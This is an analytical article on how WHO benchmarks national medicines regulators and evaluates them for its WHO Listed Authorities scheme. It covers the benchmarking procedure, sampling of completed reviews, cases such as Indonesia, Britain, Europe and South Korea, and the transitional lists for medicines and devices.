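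WHO can look more closely at two kinds of work. It can send observers on a factory inspection to assess the inspectors' "competency and attitudes", and make a field visit to see how the system for reporting side effects works. The manual describes no similar check for dossier reviewers, whose work WHO examines in the separate performance evaluation.

The marketing authorization requirements themselves are mostly about how a regulator organises its reviews. Reddy's slides quote more than a dozen of the 35. Assessors can check several of these largely by reading documents:

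- The regulator has "a defined structure with clear responsibilities" for marketing authorization.
- It has guidelines on the quality, non-clinical and clinical aspects of a product, and on the format and content of applications.
- The law allows it to rely on the decisions, reports or information of other regulators.

Written guidelines are useful because, without them, two reviewers could demand different evidence for similar products, and a company would struggle to know what to submit. But because of the provision on reliance, a well-graded regulator may have based some of its approvals on another agency's reviews.

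Other requirements concern the work itself, and assessors need records of practice to check them properly. The most valuable to a relying country is probably the requirement that the regulator apply the same criteria "regardless of the origin of or destination for the medical products". A government that wants its drug industry to grow might be tempted to be lenient with local manufacturers, or less careful about products its own citizens will never take. An assessor could accept a written policy as evidence of consistency, but a real test would be to compare completed reviews of domestic and foreign products, and of products for home use and for export.

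The GBT also requires an advisory or scientific committee that includes external experts to take part in reviews "as needed", which lets the regulator decide when to call on it. Minutes can show that the committee met and what it discussed, but they are weaker evidence that its members challenged the reviewers. The regulator must also publish and enforce a code of conduct, covering conflicts of interest, for its staff and outside advisers.

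The regulator must also set timelines for its assessments and track whether it meets them. This produces data about actual work, but the data measure speed, and a reviewer can finish sooner by asking the company fewer questions. Another sub-indicator requires the regulator to use performance indicators for marketing authorization, but its wording does not specify what they should measure.

Reddy quotes no requirement for an assessor to go back to a dossier and judge whether the reviewer reached the right conclusion. The scoring scale does make assessors check more than whether a procedure exists on paper, since a regulator cannot get full marks for one it adopted last month. Assessors may well open completed files to see whether staff followed the procedure, but a reviewer can fill in every section of the report template and still be wrong about the drug.

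A regulator may also earn a good grade by reviewing fairly simple products. In its overview of the marketing authorization fact sheets, WHO notes that new medicines can involve complex data that a regulator lacks the resources and experience to evaluate, and suggests that countries with limited resources prioritize well-established products. A regulator could follow that advice and score well without reviewing a gene therapy, for example.

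### From self-assessment to follow-up

A benchmarking starts with a request from the country. WHO cannot meet every request at once, so it sets priorities partly by whether the country exports or could export medical products, and whether other countries might come to rely on its regulator. On an introductory visit, WHO staff explain the process and map which institution does what.

The regulator then assesses itself. Its staff score every sub-indicator, justify each score, upload the evidence and suggest improvements. WHO, or an expert acting for it, checks that the evidence supports the scores and agrees with the regulator on which requirements do not apply. The regulator can revise its scores before the formal visit, and must submit the completed tool and evidence at least 14 days in advance.

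WHO staff and outside experts from other countries' regulators carry out the formal benchmarking. The regulator being assessed sees their names beforehand and can ask WHO to replace any outside expert if it gives a good reason. The team members divide the functions among themselves, read the documents and interview staff. In a simple system, one assessor may be enough for each function. The visit can take less than a week, as it did when Singapore's regulation of medical devices was benchmarked from 9 to 13 February 2026. WHO also invites regulators to fill in a set of quantitative indicators before the visit, but this is optional and does not affect their level.

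Assessors discuss their scores with the regulator's staff and try to reach a consensus. They may adjust a score. If the two sides still disagree, the WHO team explains why its score stands. After the visit, the regulator has 20 working days to comment on the draft report. It can send new evidence, including evidence that it has since fixed a problem, and WHO may change the results. The final report should follow within 180 days of the visit.

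This makes sense if the aim is to help the regulator improve, because staff are more likely to admit a weakness to people who will help them deal with it. It also lets the regulator correct mistakes by assessors who have had only a few days to understand a foreign system. The arrangement is less reassuring for an outsider who wants to know how good the regulator is, because the published level may be higher than the one the team found on its visit, and some of the improvements behind it may be only weeks old.

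WHO describes the institutional development plan, rather than the grade, as the key output of benchmarking. The assessors make at least one recommendation for each sub-indicator that the country has not fully implemented. The plan turns these recommendations into activities with deadlines, responsible officers and estimated costs, normally over two to three years. The regulator owns the plan and has to carry it out, though WHO and donors may help with training and money.

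Tanzania's evaluation shows how one stage leads to the next. In the first half of 2018, WHO helped the regulators of the mainland and of Zanzibar to assess themselves, evaluated them formally and required changes. By December, Tanzania had become the first African country with a confirmed level 3 system.

After a country reaches level 3, WHO typically benchmarks it again every three to seven years, either by visiting or by reviewing documents. It should do so sooner if something important changes, such as the law, or if an incident casts doubt on the system. South Africa reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022, and SAHPRA (2026) reports that WHO confirmed the level in August 2026, after a new benchmarking and a review by an advisory group. Unlike the old "stringent" label, a maturity level comes up for review, but other countries may be relying on a grade that is several years old.

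### How many countries are at each level

According to Sillo (2020), in *WHO Listed Authorities Framework*, 53 of WHO's 194 member states were at level 3 or 4 in November 2020. WHO's 2022 slides and Reddy's training slides give the figures for other years:

| Date | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 100 | 44 | 50 |
| November 2020 | 100 | 41 | 53 |
| June 2022 | 98 | 40 | 56 |
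| March 2023 | 98 | 39 | 57 |

The top group grew by only seven countries in more than four years. According to WHO, two in three regulators were still below level 3 in 2025, so the pace does not seem to have picked up much.

These totals are less solid than they look because WHO had not benchmarked most of the countries in them. Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues explain that WHO estimated the other countries' levels from assessments with older tools or from their status as stringent regulatory authorities. According to Reddy's list, 34 countries had been formally benchmarked with the GBT by March 2023, and another 61 had only assessed themselves. At least 23 of the 57 countries at level 3 or 4 must therefore have had no formal GBT assessment. Where WHO based its estimate on SRA status, the total carries over the old assumption that these regulators were good, so it cannot be used as evidence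 for that assumption.

WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026) is a better guide, because the regulators on it have been benchmarked against the GBT. It also covers level 4, and the current version dates from 24 August 2026. According to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), the African countries at level 3 besides Mozambique are Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

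Keeping the list up to date takes experienced staff. The WHO department responsible for it supported or carried out 24 self-assessments and formal benchmarkings in 2025, but lost 35 experienced staff that year. As more countries reach level 3, the department will have more countries to re-benchmark.

### A tool for building capacity

The WHO staff who run the system warn against reading too much into the levels. One official at WHO headquarters told Broojerdi and colleagues, in interviews published in 2024, that the "GBT was never designed to be used for performance assessment". The official said it was meant to build capacity, not to guide reliance in procurement.

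Much of the procedure fits that account. When WHO's team presents its findings, it is supposed to build on the regulator's strengths and avoid comparing it with other regulators. After a self-assessment, WHO staff may not tell a country its overall level, to avoid discouraging it. A purchaser choosing between suppliers in two countries, however, needs to compare their regulators.

Still, the official's "never" is too strong. The manual says maturity levels help to identify more advanced systems, which should make reliance easier. WHO's slides are headed "Performance Maturity Levels", so readers may understandably think the levels measure performance. WHO's early plans for the new list also defined listed authorities by their maturity level.

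WHO also uses the levels to decide which vaccines are eligible for prequalification. A vaccine is eligible only if it comes from a country whose regulatory system is at level 3 or higher. This use is easier to defend than treating a level as proof that a regulator reviews products well, because WHO still assesses each eligible vaccine itself.

In their 2024 paper, Broojerdi and colleagues worry most that people will wrongly believe regulators at level 4 are the most competent. The breakdown of sub-indicators supports their concern, at least for reviewing medicines. Of the 56 sub-indicators that WHO reserves for level 4, 22 concern the system as a whole and only four concern marketing authorization, so a country could rise from level 3 to level 4 with very little change in how its reviewers assess a dossier.

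## How does WHO examine the reviewers' actual work?

A regulator that wants to become a WHO Listed Authority has to pass a performance evaluation. In the full evaluation, unlike in benchmarking, experts read some of the regulator's completed reviews and judge their quality. WHO did this for Indonesia's regulator. It skipped this step for Britain's regulator and the European network because it considered that other evidence already showed how well they worked. That evidence is fairly strong on factory inspections and laboratories but weak on reviews of medicines.

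### What a regulator needs for a listing

The process begins with a request from the country, which can seek a listing for some functions and types of product and not others. WHO checks that the regulator is eligible, and the two sides agree on a written plan for the evaluation. In WHO's *Regulatory Updates* (2023), a set of slides for manufacturers and suppliers, the evaluation has four components:

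- The regulator must fully implement all the relevant GBT requirements at levels 1 to 3.
- It must fully implement the level 4 requirements that WHO has made mandatory for a listing.
- It must get acceptable scores on a set of performance indicators, which are not part of the GBT.
- It must do well when WHO examines samples of its work with the performance evaluation tools.

A regulator that fails on any of these cannot be listed. This standard is stricter than level 3, which allows a few unfinished requirements. If the gap is in the part of the GBT that covers the whole regulatory system, such as doubts about the regulator's independence, the regulator cannot be listed for any function.

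WHO is more lenient about the performance indicators. A regulator fails only if it scores "not implemented" on any of them, so it can pass without fully implementing them all.

According to *Implementing the WHO-listed authority framework* (Salvati, 2024), a regulator has to meet 31 requirements at levels 1 to 3 and three of the four at level 4 for marketing authorization. The three performance indicators appear to be whether it gives companies regulatory and scientific advice, keeps to its timelines and publishes its decisions. A regulator could do all three and still approve a drug on poor evidence. How much the evaluation reveals about the quality of reviews therefore depends mainly on the samples of work.

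WHO's policy requires a regulator to reach overall level 3 on the GBT before its performance evaluation can start. But WHO also lets every regulator on the transitional list start, including the former SRAs, which generally had not been benchmarked with the GBT. For them, having been an SRA in effect substitutes for reaching level 3.

WHO's estimates for each step of the process, given in Khadem Broojerdi's slides *WHO Listed Authorities (WLA) and promoting reliance* (2022), total 270 to 390 days. The performance evaluation makes up 60 to 180 of those days.

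### How experts check completed reviews

WHO has tools for sampling a regulator's work in five of the eight functions. For marketing authorization and clinical trials oversight, experts review the regulator's completed assessments. They also make a field visit to see how the regulator handles reports of side effects, watch its inspectors carry out an inspection, and review its laboratory's work. WHO's slides show no such tool for licensing, market surveillance or lot release, so a listing for those functions depends on the GBT requirements and the performance indicators.

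WHO's *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities* is 272 pages long and covers the technical details for each function. Salvati summarises the tool for marketing authorization. Experts take two or three of the regulator's completed assessments and check them against 24 items:

| What the experts examine | Items |
|---|---|
| Application process | 3 |
| Quality of the assessment report | 11 |
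| Completeness of the report | 4 |
| Scientific rigour on clinical, quality and non-clinical data | 3 |
| Scientific opinion and outcome | 1 |
| Follow-up after the assessment | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** |

This examines the reviewers' work much more closely than the GBT does. To judge the rigour of a clinical assessment, an expert has to consider whether the reviewers noticed the trials' weak points and whether the data support their conclusion.

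Only four of the 24 items concern scientific rigour or the final opinion, while 15 concern the quality and completeness of the report. The count may be misleading, since an expert could easily spend longer on the clinical item than on all 15 items about the report. Still, a report could do well on those items even if its analysis is flawed.

A bigger limitation is the size of the sample. Suppose one in ten of a regulator's reviews contains a serious mistake, and the experts pick three at random and always recognise a bad one. They would still find nothing wrong about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). They would need to read 29 reviews to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

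A small sample is better at exposing bad habits. If an agency's reviewers never question a company's statistics, for example, an expert could notice that in almost any review of a clinical trial. WHO can also improve its chances of catching errors by choosing difficult cases, where a weak reviewer is more likely to make a mistake.

Two or three reviews also cannot cover every kind of medicine in a listing. WHO's listings for medicines include generics, new chemical drugs, biological medicines and close copies of biological medicines, so a sample that small will miss at least one of the four. A country that wants to rely on the regulator for a complicated biological medicine would need to know whether the experts had looked at a review of one.

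### Three routes to the same list

Regulators can reach the list by three routes, depending on what WHO already knows about them:

| Route | Who can use it | GBT requirements that WHO examines | Samples of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Regulators at level 3 or 4 that are not on the transitional list | All at levels 1 to 3, and the mandatory ones at level 4 | Yes |
| Streamlined | Transitional authorities with a GBT grade or an older WHO or regional assessment | Those that it has not assessed before | Yes, unless it accepts an earlier check |
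| Abridged | SRAs, and vaccine regulators that WHO already considered "highly performing" | A pre-selected set | No |

WHO piloted the routes with the regulators of Switzerland, South Korea and Singapore, which became the first three WLAs in October 2023. South Korea took the streamlined route. Switzerland was the only SRA of the three, so it fits the abridged route, and by elimination Singapore fits the standard one. According to Broojerdi and colleagues, WHO simplified the evaluation after the pilots and a public consultation, partly to make it more affordable.

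Using existing evidence saves scarce experts' time, but the abridged route leaves out the part of the evaluation that comes closest to assessing the quality of reviews. According to Khadem Broojerdi, the remaining requirements mainly target good regulatory practice and quality management, which concern how an agency runs itself.

This route, which lets a regulator skip the sampling, is also open only to former SRAs. It excludes other regulators even if they reached level 4 after years of work.

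### Indonesia: WHO chose the reviews

Indonesia is a major producer of vaccines that United Nations agencies buy for low-income countries. Its regulator, BPOM, applied for a listing in March 2024. BPOM had been at level 3 for vaccines since 2019, and it took the streamlined route.

BPOM first assessed itself against selected GBT requirements and the performance indicators, and WHO checked the results by reading the documents. According to WHO's *Performance Evaluation Report* on BPOM, WHO then chose the vaccine applications for the sample of reviews. This is an important safeguard because a regulator that picked its own sample would be tempted to submit its best work.

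BPOM applied WHO's tool to its own reviews and uploaded the results with supporting evidence. WHO's team analysed the material remotely between September and November 2025. The team therefore started from BPOM's own account, but could use the evidence to challenge it.

WHO describes the outcome as "satisfactory". Its report does not give the number of applications sampled or name the vaccines, and it mentions no weaknesses in the reviews. A country that wants to rely on BPOM can learn that experts examined and accepted BPOM's reviews, but not how close the decision was.

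In two areas, WHO replaced its own check with existing evidence about the same kind of work. It did not observe BPOM's factory inspectors, because Indonesia belongs to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body for the authorities that inspect medicine factories. It also skipped the laboratory review, because BPOM's laboratory already tests vaccines for WHO under contract.

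In December 2025 WHO's advisory group recommended listing BPOM for vaccines only, and for five functions: marketing authorization, licensing, laboratory testing, lot release, and inspection of manufacturing, storage and distribution. WHO's team had spent a week in Indonesia in August examining how BPOM monitors side effects and inspects clinical trials, and later examined its assessments of trial applications. The recommended listing does not cover any of these activities.

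WHO's report does not explain the omission. BPOM may have fallen short in these areas, or WHO may have wanted more evidence. Either way, a regulator can apparently go through a check without getting the corresponding listing, which is somewhat reassuring about the evaluation as a whole.

WHO has listed Indonesia's regulator, BPOM, but a hospital buying Indonesian antibiotics can conclude nothing from that alone. A country importing an Indonesian vaccine also can't assume that BPOM is good at spotting side effects after approval.

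An official at a United Nations purchasing agency told Broojerdi and colleagues that the biggest challenge of the new list is that buyers have to keep track of which functions each regulator is listed for. Another interviewee, from a partner organisation, said in effect that no small agency is equally good at everything. A simpler list that didn't separate functions would bring back the main fault of the old blanket label.

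### Britain and Europe: no samples of work

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied in November 2024. It qualified for the abridged route because it had been an SRA for medicines and a "highly performing" regulator for vaccines. Britain left the European Union after the 2015 cut-off date for SRAs, so the agency no longer works within the network it belonged to when it became one.

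WHO's *Performance Evaluation Summary Report* on the MHRA describes a ten-week evaluation from April to June 2025. The MHRA assessed itself against the pre-selected requirements and the indicators. WHO read the self-assessment and the supporting evidence, and held three online interviews to clarify particular points. The report marks all five tools that sample actual work as "NA".

WHO found that the MHRA met the requirements, and praised its framework for defining staff competencies and its long practice of publishing decisions with reasons. The advisory group recommended listing the MHRA for both medicines and vaccines, in every relevant function except market surveillance. WHO's report does not explain that exception.

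WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2025) announced Britain's listing together with those of Canada and Japan, and described "a rigorous performance evaluation process". Britain's evaluation did not include the expert review of completed assessments that Indonesia went through.

The European evaluation covered many more agencies. The network consists of the European Commission, EMA and the medicines regulators of 30 countries. Because they work under the same legislation, WHO treated them as a single authority, so all of them could qualify through one evaluation. WHO's *Performance Evaluation Summary Report* on the network gives its scope:

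- WHO examined 45 of the GBT's 268 sub-indicators, 29 of them at level 3 and 16 at level 4.
- It classed 21 of the 45 as "for information only", though it asked for more details when it thought them necessary.
- It examined all the performance indicators but used none of the tools for sampling work.

The group that runs the network's own benchmarking programme coordinated the self-assessment. WHO then asked the regulators of all 30 countries for documented evidence on at least one indicator each, partly to confirm that every country performed at the same level in all functions. This could reveal a country that was ignoring a common procedure, but one or a few pieces of evidence from each country are far too little to show that 30 agencies are equally good at eight functions.

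The result was a recommendation to list every agency in the network, including Liechtenstein's, for all functions, for both medicines and vaccines. WHO's policy may explain how such a small agency can qualify, because it counts a regulator as performing a function even if the regulator delegates it to another country's authority under a legal arrangement. A country that wants to use a review from a small member of the network should therefore find out who did it.

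### Can other evidence replace a sample of reviews?

In both reports, WHO says it left out the tools because other mechanisms already provide "sufficient evidence" of performance in all functions. Its examples are prequalified products, products it has cleared for emergency use, and membership of PIC/S. For Europe, it also mentions a network of official medicines laboratories.

Membership of PIC/S and of the laboratory network is good evidence about a regulator's factory inspections and testing, respectively. But a regulator with excellent factory inspectors can still have reviewers who misread clinical trials. WHO seems to have recognised this in Indonesia, where it accepted PIC/S membership instead of observing factory inspectors but still examined a sample of vaccine reviews.

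Prequalification is more relevant because it involves assessing the product. If WHO's assessors reviewed a dossier from scratch after the MHRA had approved the same medicine, they could compare the two reviews and see whether the MHRA had missed anything. For products from SRAs, however, WHO generally uses an abridged procedure that relies on the SRA's assessment. According to WHO's report on the MHRA, companies under the agency's supervision have benefited from this procedure for both medicines and vaccines.

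By December 2024 WHO had prequalified nine finished medicines from Britain and 34 from the United States, all through the abridged procedure, according to a WHO table presented at the same session as Salvati's slides. These prequalifications mostly show that WHO trusted the SRAs' reviews, so they are not independent evidence that the trust was justified.

The table includes full assessments of some products from the European network, among them seven from Spain and four from France. These could have been useful if WHO had compared its findings with the national reviewers', but its report on the network mentions no such comparison.

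Europe's own checks do not fill the gap either. The network benchmarks its agencies, runs joint audits of its factory inspectorates, and audits and visits its laboratories. WHO describes the benchmarking as an assessment of "systems and processes", which makes it more like the GBT than like a sample of reviews.

Indonesia's case makes WHO's reason harder to accept. Indonesia also belongs to PIC/S and produces prequalified vaccines, yet WHO's experts still examined BPOM's vaccine reviews. They would not have needed to if this kind of evidence were enough to establish the quality of reviews.

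There are better reasons for examining these agencies less closely. Committees with members from many national regulators evaluate the medicines that go through EMA, so reviewers from other agencies can challenge the work before the European Commission decides. The MHRA publishes the reasons for its decisions, so outside specialists can look for mistakes. Both arrangements give a relying country some information about the reviews themselves, though EMA's committees do not normally evaluate medicines that a single country authorises through its national procedure.

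These are good reasons to trust the agencies, but they also weaken the case for skipping the sample. The expert review covers only two or three assessments, which an agency that already publishes its reasoning could easily supply. Reviewing them would have taken WHO far less work than a full benchmarking, and would have shown that the former SRAs had passed the same test of their reviewing as the newcomers.

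### South Korea: the top grade without a full listing

South Korea's regulator, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS), applied in November 2021. WHO's assessors examined it between April and October 2022, and it reached level 4 for medicines and vaccines at the end of November. MFDS (2022) lists marketing authorization among the functions assessed. From February to May 2023, WHO remotely evaluated the ministry's performance in marketing authorization and clinical trials oversight.

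The listing that followed in October 2023 was narrower than the grade. WHO (2023) lists South Korea for all eight functions for vaccines but only six for medicines, leaving out marketing authorization. For both types of product, the inspection listing excludes inspections of clinical trials.

So a Korean company could point to a regulator with WHO's highest grade and a place on the new list, but the listing did not cover the regulator's decisions to approve medicines (marketing authorization), the function that buyers of medicines care about most. Readers could easily have missed this. An opinion article in Asia Business Daily described the listing as covering eight functions, including marketing authorization, for pharmaceuticals and vaccines.

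WHO had listed MFDS for the missing functions by August 2025. *MFDS Fully Listed for All Functions as a WHO Listed Authority(WLA)* (Oh, 2025) reports that this followed additional assessment of marketing authorization and of the clinical trial part of inspection.

Neither WHO's list nor the Korean announcement explains why MFDS's 2023 listing left out marketing authorization for medicines. The benchmarking grade is an unlikely cause, since MFDS already held level 4 for medicines. A general fault in its procedures would probably have delayed the vaccine listing too, so the cause seems specific to medicines. The experts may have found weaknesses in the sample of medicine reviews, or they may not have examined enough reviews by then. The second is plausible because South Korea's place on the transitional list covered only vaccines.

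The Korean case confirms that WHO does not treat maturity level 4 as sufficient for a listing, even for a function it has benchmarked. It does not establish that a regulator with the top grade was producing poor reviews. The difference still mattered in practice, because for more than a year and a half a country that chose regulators by maturity level could have relied on Korean approvals of medicines, while one that followed the new list strictly would have waited.

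### The advisory group and the life of a listing

WHO's staff present their findings to a technical advisory group, which first met in September 2023 to consider the three pilots. The group has 14 members from all six WHO regions, according to Shetty (2023), in *Swiss, Singapore and Korean Regulatory Agencies Become First to Receive New WHO Listing*. Representatives of the candidate regulator can attend an open session to describe their system, and Indonesia's also answered the members' questions. The group then recommends whether to list the regulator and for what, and WHO decides.

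An outside group is useful because a listing can be worth a lot of money. A WHO official told Broojerdi and colleagues that politicians and manufacturers often press WHO hard to list their regulator, especially where governments want more local production. WHO can resist more easily if independent experts have to examine the case first.

But the group works from WHO's evaluation report. Under the policy, the group's review gives additional assurance that WHO followed the proper process and that the findings support the decision. The group can object that the evidence is too thin, but it does not take its own sample to fill the gap. In Britain's case, the report contained no results from the expert review of completed assessments, because WHO had not carried one out.

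The policy also commits WHO to publishing the scope of each listing, the evidence it reviewed and the process it followed. WHO did not do this at first, and the October 2023 list had only "TBC" in the column for listing summaries. It has since produced the reports on Britain, the European network and Indonesia, which are more informative about the steps in the evaluation than about what the assessors found wrong.

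The first five-year listings, for Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea, come up for renewal in October 2028. WHO will decide how thoroughly to examine each regulator based on the risk. A renewed listing has no expiry date, and WHO relies on continuous monitoring after that. If an event or a change raises serious doubts about a regulator, WHO re-evaluates it on the points of concern. WHO consults the regulator and the advisory group before removing it from the list.

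Continuous monitoring should pick up visible changes, such as a new law that weakens the regulator's independence or a scandal over a contaminated medicine. A gradual decline in the quality of reviews is harder to notice, and the policy does not require experts to read a fresh sample of reviews at renewal. A former SRA that entered by the abridged route could therefore receive a listing that never expires without WHO ever having used its tool to examine the agency's reviews.

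## Does the new list pick out competent regulators better than the old one?

So far, WHO's new list consists of every former stringent regulatory authority (SRA) plus the regulators of South Korea, Singapore and Indonesia. If WHO judged those three correctly, the new list fixes three mistaken exclusions. But the new evaluation has not yet excluded any former SRA, and nobody appears to have published a study of whether listed regulators make better decisions than unlisted ones.

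### Who got in

WHO has added regulators in four rounds:

| Announced | Regulators added | Total authorities | Never SRAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Switzerland, South Korea, Singapore | 3 | 2 |
| May 2024 | United States, the European network | 36 | 2 |
| August 2025 | Canada, Japan, Britain | 39 | 2 |
| December 2025 | Australia, Indonesia | 41 | 3 |

When WHO (2025) announced the last two, it counted 41 authorities from 39 countries. The matching list, published on 22 December (WHO, 2025), was still current in August 2026. WHO's annual report gives 38 countries, probably because it leaves out Liechtenstein, which is on the list but is not a WHO member state.

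Without the three newcomers, 38 authorities remain. These include Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, which WHO's *List of transitional WLAs* classes as a vaccine regulator and not as an SRA. It is fair to include it because Germany held the SRA label through the European Union.

The figure of 38 out of 41 overstates how closely the new list copies the old one, because 32 of the 41 authorities belong to the European network and qualified together through a single evaluation. If the network counts once, WHO has listed ten applicants, seven of them former SRAs and three new.

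WHO describes the result as "a broader and more inclusive geography of regulatory excellence". Indonesia's regulator is the first from a middle-income country to earn a listing on its own. But all three newcomers are in Asia, and the list still has no regulator from Africa or Latin America, a gap that was one of the complaints about the SRA label.

### Competent, or lightly tested?

The former SRAs could all pass because they are all competent or because the test is too easy. The results don't show which explanation is right, and the second is hard to dismiss because WHO reads none of a regulator's completed reviews on the abridged route.

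A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the difficulty of the test matters. Suppose that 90 of 100 agencies with good reputations are competent, and that all 90 pass the test, along with eight of the ten weak ones. An agency that passes then has a 92% chance of being competent (90 out of 98), barely more than the 90% chance it had before the test. If a harder test let through only four of the weak agencies, the chance would be 96%.

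Now suppose there are 100 agencies that outsiders know less about, and only 60 are competent. If 40% of the weak ones again pass the closer examination, the chance that a listed agency is competent rises from 60% to 79%. A demanding test is therefore most useful for regulators without an established reputation, which is a reasonable argument for assigning WHO's scarce experts to newcomers. It also means that a former SRA's listing adds little to what buyers already believed about it.

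The scope of the listings follows the same pattern. In December 2024, according to Salvati, 34 of the 36 authorities were listed for every function, for both medicines and vaccines. The exceptions were South Korea and Singapore, the only two that had never been SRAs. They may have been weaker in some areas, or WHO may have examined them more closely. Singapore's first listing also lacked market surveillance, which WHO added in May 2024, according to WHO's *Largest number of regulatory agencies for medical products approved* (2024).

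Britain went through the abridged route without being listed for market surveillance, which is some evidence that the route is more than a formality. But a regulator chooses which functions to apply for and can fix gaps during the evaluation. WHO announces the regulators that succeed, so there would be little public record of an agency that gave up halfway. The lack of visible failures is therefore weak evidence either way.

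For the FDA and EMA, competence is the more plausible explanation. The evidence, which mostly predates the new list, includes their long records and the reasons they publish for their decisions. It is less clear whether the smaller members of the European network, which qualified as part of a group, are competent.

### Medical devices, and membership again

In July 2026 WHO published its first transitional list for medical devices, which also covers diagnostic tests. Its 12 entries are Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European network for devices, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Britain and the United States.

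WHO (2026) compiled this list from two sources. One is the device regulators that WHO's prequalification programme already recognised. The other is the management committee of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which regulators work to bring their device rules closer together. WHO used the committee's membership as of 30 June 2026, the day before the date on the list.

This is much like the old SRA definition, including the cut-off date. A seat on the committee shows that other regulators are willing to work with an agency, but not that its reviewers can spot a faulty heart valve. Membership therefore doesn't support the description in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) of the transitional system as recognising bodies that have "demonstrated effective oversight".

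WHO can defend the list, which it calls transitional, by pointing out that it intends to evaluate the regulators on it. The SRA scheme never included such evaluations. The new list also differs from the old group by including Brazil, China and Russia. Countries with no device reviewers need another regulator to rely on now, and the purchasing agencies in Broojerdi and colleagues' interviews wanted WHO to extend its scheme to devices urgently. Evaluating every regulator first would have taken years. Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*, reported only one formal benchmarking of a device regulator, Singapore's, in the months before the list came out.

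The list's weak point is that it has no fixed end date. It remains valid for five years from the day WHO publishes its guidance on evaluating device regulators. Until then, countries have a list based partly on membership, and no date by which one based on evaluation must replace it.

### Who is still waiting

The transitional list for medicines and vaccines expires on 31 March 2027. It named 20 national regulators that had never been SRAs. Three of them now have a listing, and 17 were still without one on the latest list. They got onto the transitional list in different ways:

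- Eight had reached maturity level 3: Egypt, India, Serbia, Thailand and Viet Nam for vaccines, and Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania for medicines.
- Six were regional reference authorities in the Americas: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Mexico.
- China, Iran and Russia had only their standing as "functional" vaccine regulators under WHO's older assessments.

This does not show that 17 regulators failed, because the scheme is voluntary and some of them may never have applied. WHO also chooses whom to evaluate first. Its criteria, according to Salvati, include a candidate's readiness and the expected effort, which both favour agencies that need little checking. In December 2024, the last four SRAs were among the six candidates in the queue.

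WHO aims for every regulator on the transitional list to become a WLA or be at maturity level 3 or 4 by 2027. If Ghana isn't listed by then, it can still point to its maturity level, but a regulator whose standing rests only on an older scheme could lose that standing. China, for example, had arranged a benchmarking for vaccines in 2022 but not for medicines. A WHO director told Ravelo that China's medicines system was fragmented between provinces and lacked central coordination.

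Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, shows how hard the process can be for a large agency that was never an SRA. It had planned to host WHO's on-site audits in the second quarter of 2025 and to join the list by the end of that year. In April 2026 its director postponed the audits to the last quarter of 2026 and the listing to the first quarter of 2027. Safatle (2026), in *Voto Nº 112/2026/SEI/DIRETOR-PRESIDENTE/ANVISA*, explains that the audit had proved more complex and laborious than either WHO or Anvisa expected.

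Anvisa caused part of the delay. According to its *Executive Summary*, Anvisa received an evaluation report in 2025 and drew up an action plan. Staff presented the plan to the agency's directors that July. Then new directors arrived and the agency waited for their decision, so the plan did not reach WHO until 20 March 2026. In January, Anvisa had also asked WHO whether the evaluation could leave out the rules on distributing and storing medicines.

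Safatle warns that if Anvisa doesn't make progress in time, it could lose both its status as a regional reference authority and its WHO standing for vaccines. The new schedule leaves no room for delay. Britain's evaluation, by contrast, took ten weeks. Brazil's experience suggests that the full process puts real pressure on regulators, but also that WHO has applied that pressure mostly to those outside the old group.

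Even a fast evaluation had to begin by early July 2026, based on WHO's estimate of how long the process takes, so any regulator that started later has probably missed its chance.

### The United States outside WHO

The FDA is the most widely known regulator on the list, and the US government has left WHO, which runs the list. The US health department's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) dates the completion to 22 January 2026. But according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, WHO holds that the withdrawal isn't complete until the United States pays what it owes, which was $278 million at the time.

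WHO doesn't appear to have announced any change to the FDA's listing, and the American withdrawal from WHO probably doesn't end it. Liechtenstein's regulator is listed even though the country isn't a WHO member, and WHO put the FDA on its transitional list for devices in July 2026, almost six months after the withdrawal.

Keeping the FDA's listing meaningful will be harder. WHO approved the FDA in the same round as the European agencies, whose listings are due for renewal in June 2029. If the FDA's listing has the same five-year term, it will be due at about the same time. To re-examine the agency, WHO would need its documents and staff time, but HHS reports that the United States has stopped taking part in WHO's committees and technical working groups. If the FDA declined to cooperate, WHO would have to renew the listing on old evidence or remove a regulator that much of the world relies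 on.

This could come up before 2029. In a post about layoffs at the FDA, GHTC, an American coalition that campaigns for global health research, warns that reduced capacity could slow the agency's reviews and inspections and eventually end its status as the "gold standard". The warning is a prediction, not a finding that reviews have got worse. The SRA label could not have reflected such a decline. WHO's policy now allows it to re-evaluate a regulator when serious doubts arise, though doing so to the FDA would take some courage.

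The withdrawal may do more damage to WHO's ability to run the scheme. According to CIDRAP, the United States had supplied about 20% of WHO's operating budget. The responsible department had already lost 35 experienced staff in 2025. The remaining staff have to finish the transitional evaluations, begin on devices and prepare the first renewals, which are due in 2028.

### What people inside the scheme think of it

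The main study of how the scheme works in practice is a set of interviews by Broojerdi and colleagues. WHO funded the study and employed its authors, but they declared no financial relationships that could be a conflict of interest. One interviewer spoke to 27 people by video between September 2023 and April 2024, for 45 to 60 minutes each. WHO or the participants' own organisations nominated them.

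Six of the 27 worked for WHO, ten for regulators that were listed or on the transitional list, and six for United Nations purchasing agencies. Three came from partner organisations, including the drug industry's international federation. Only two worked for regulators that the study selected because they rely on others (South Africa's and Ghana's), so the results draw very little on the views of the people the list is meant to help most.

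The participants' praise is somewhat unreliable, since many had helped build the scheme or had invested in joining it. Much of it was also for benefits they still expected, because WHO had listed only three regulators by the time the interviews ended. Their complaints are more credible because the authors had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

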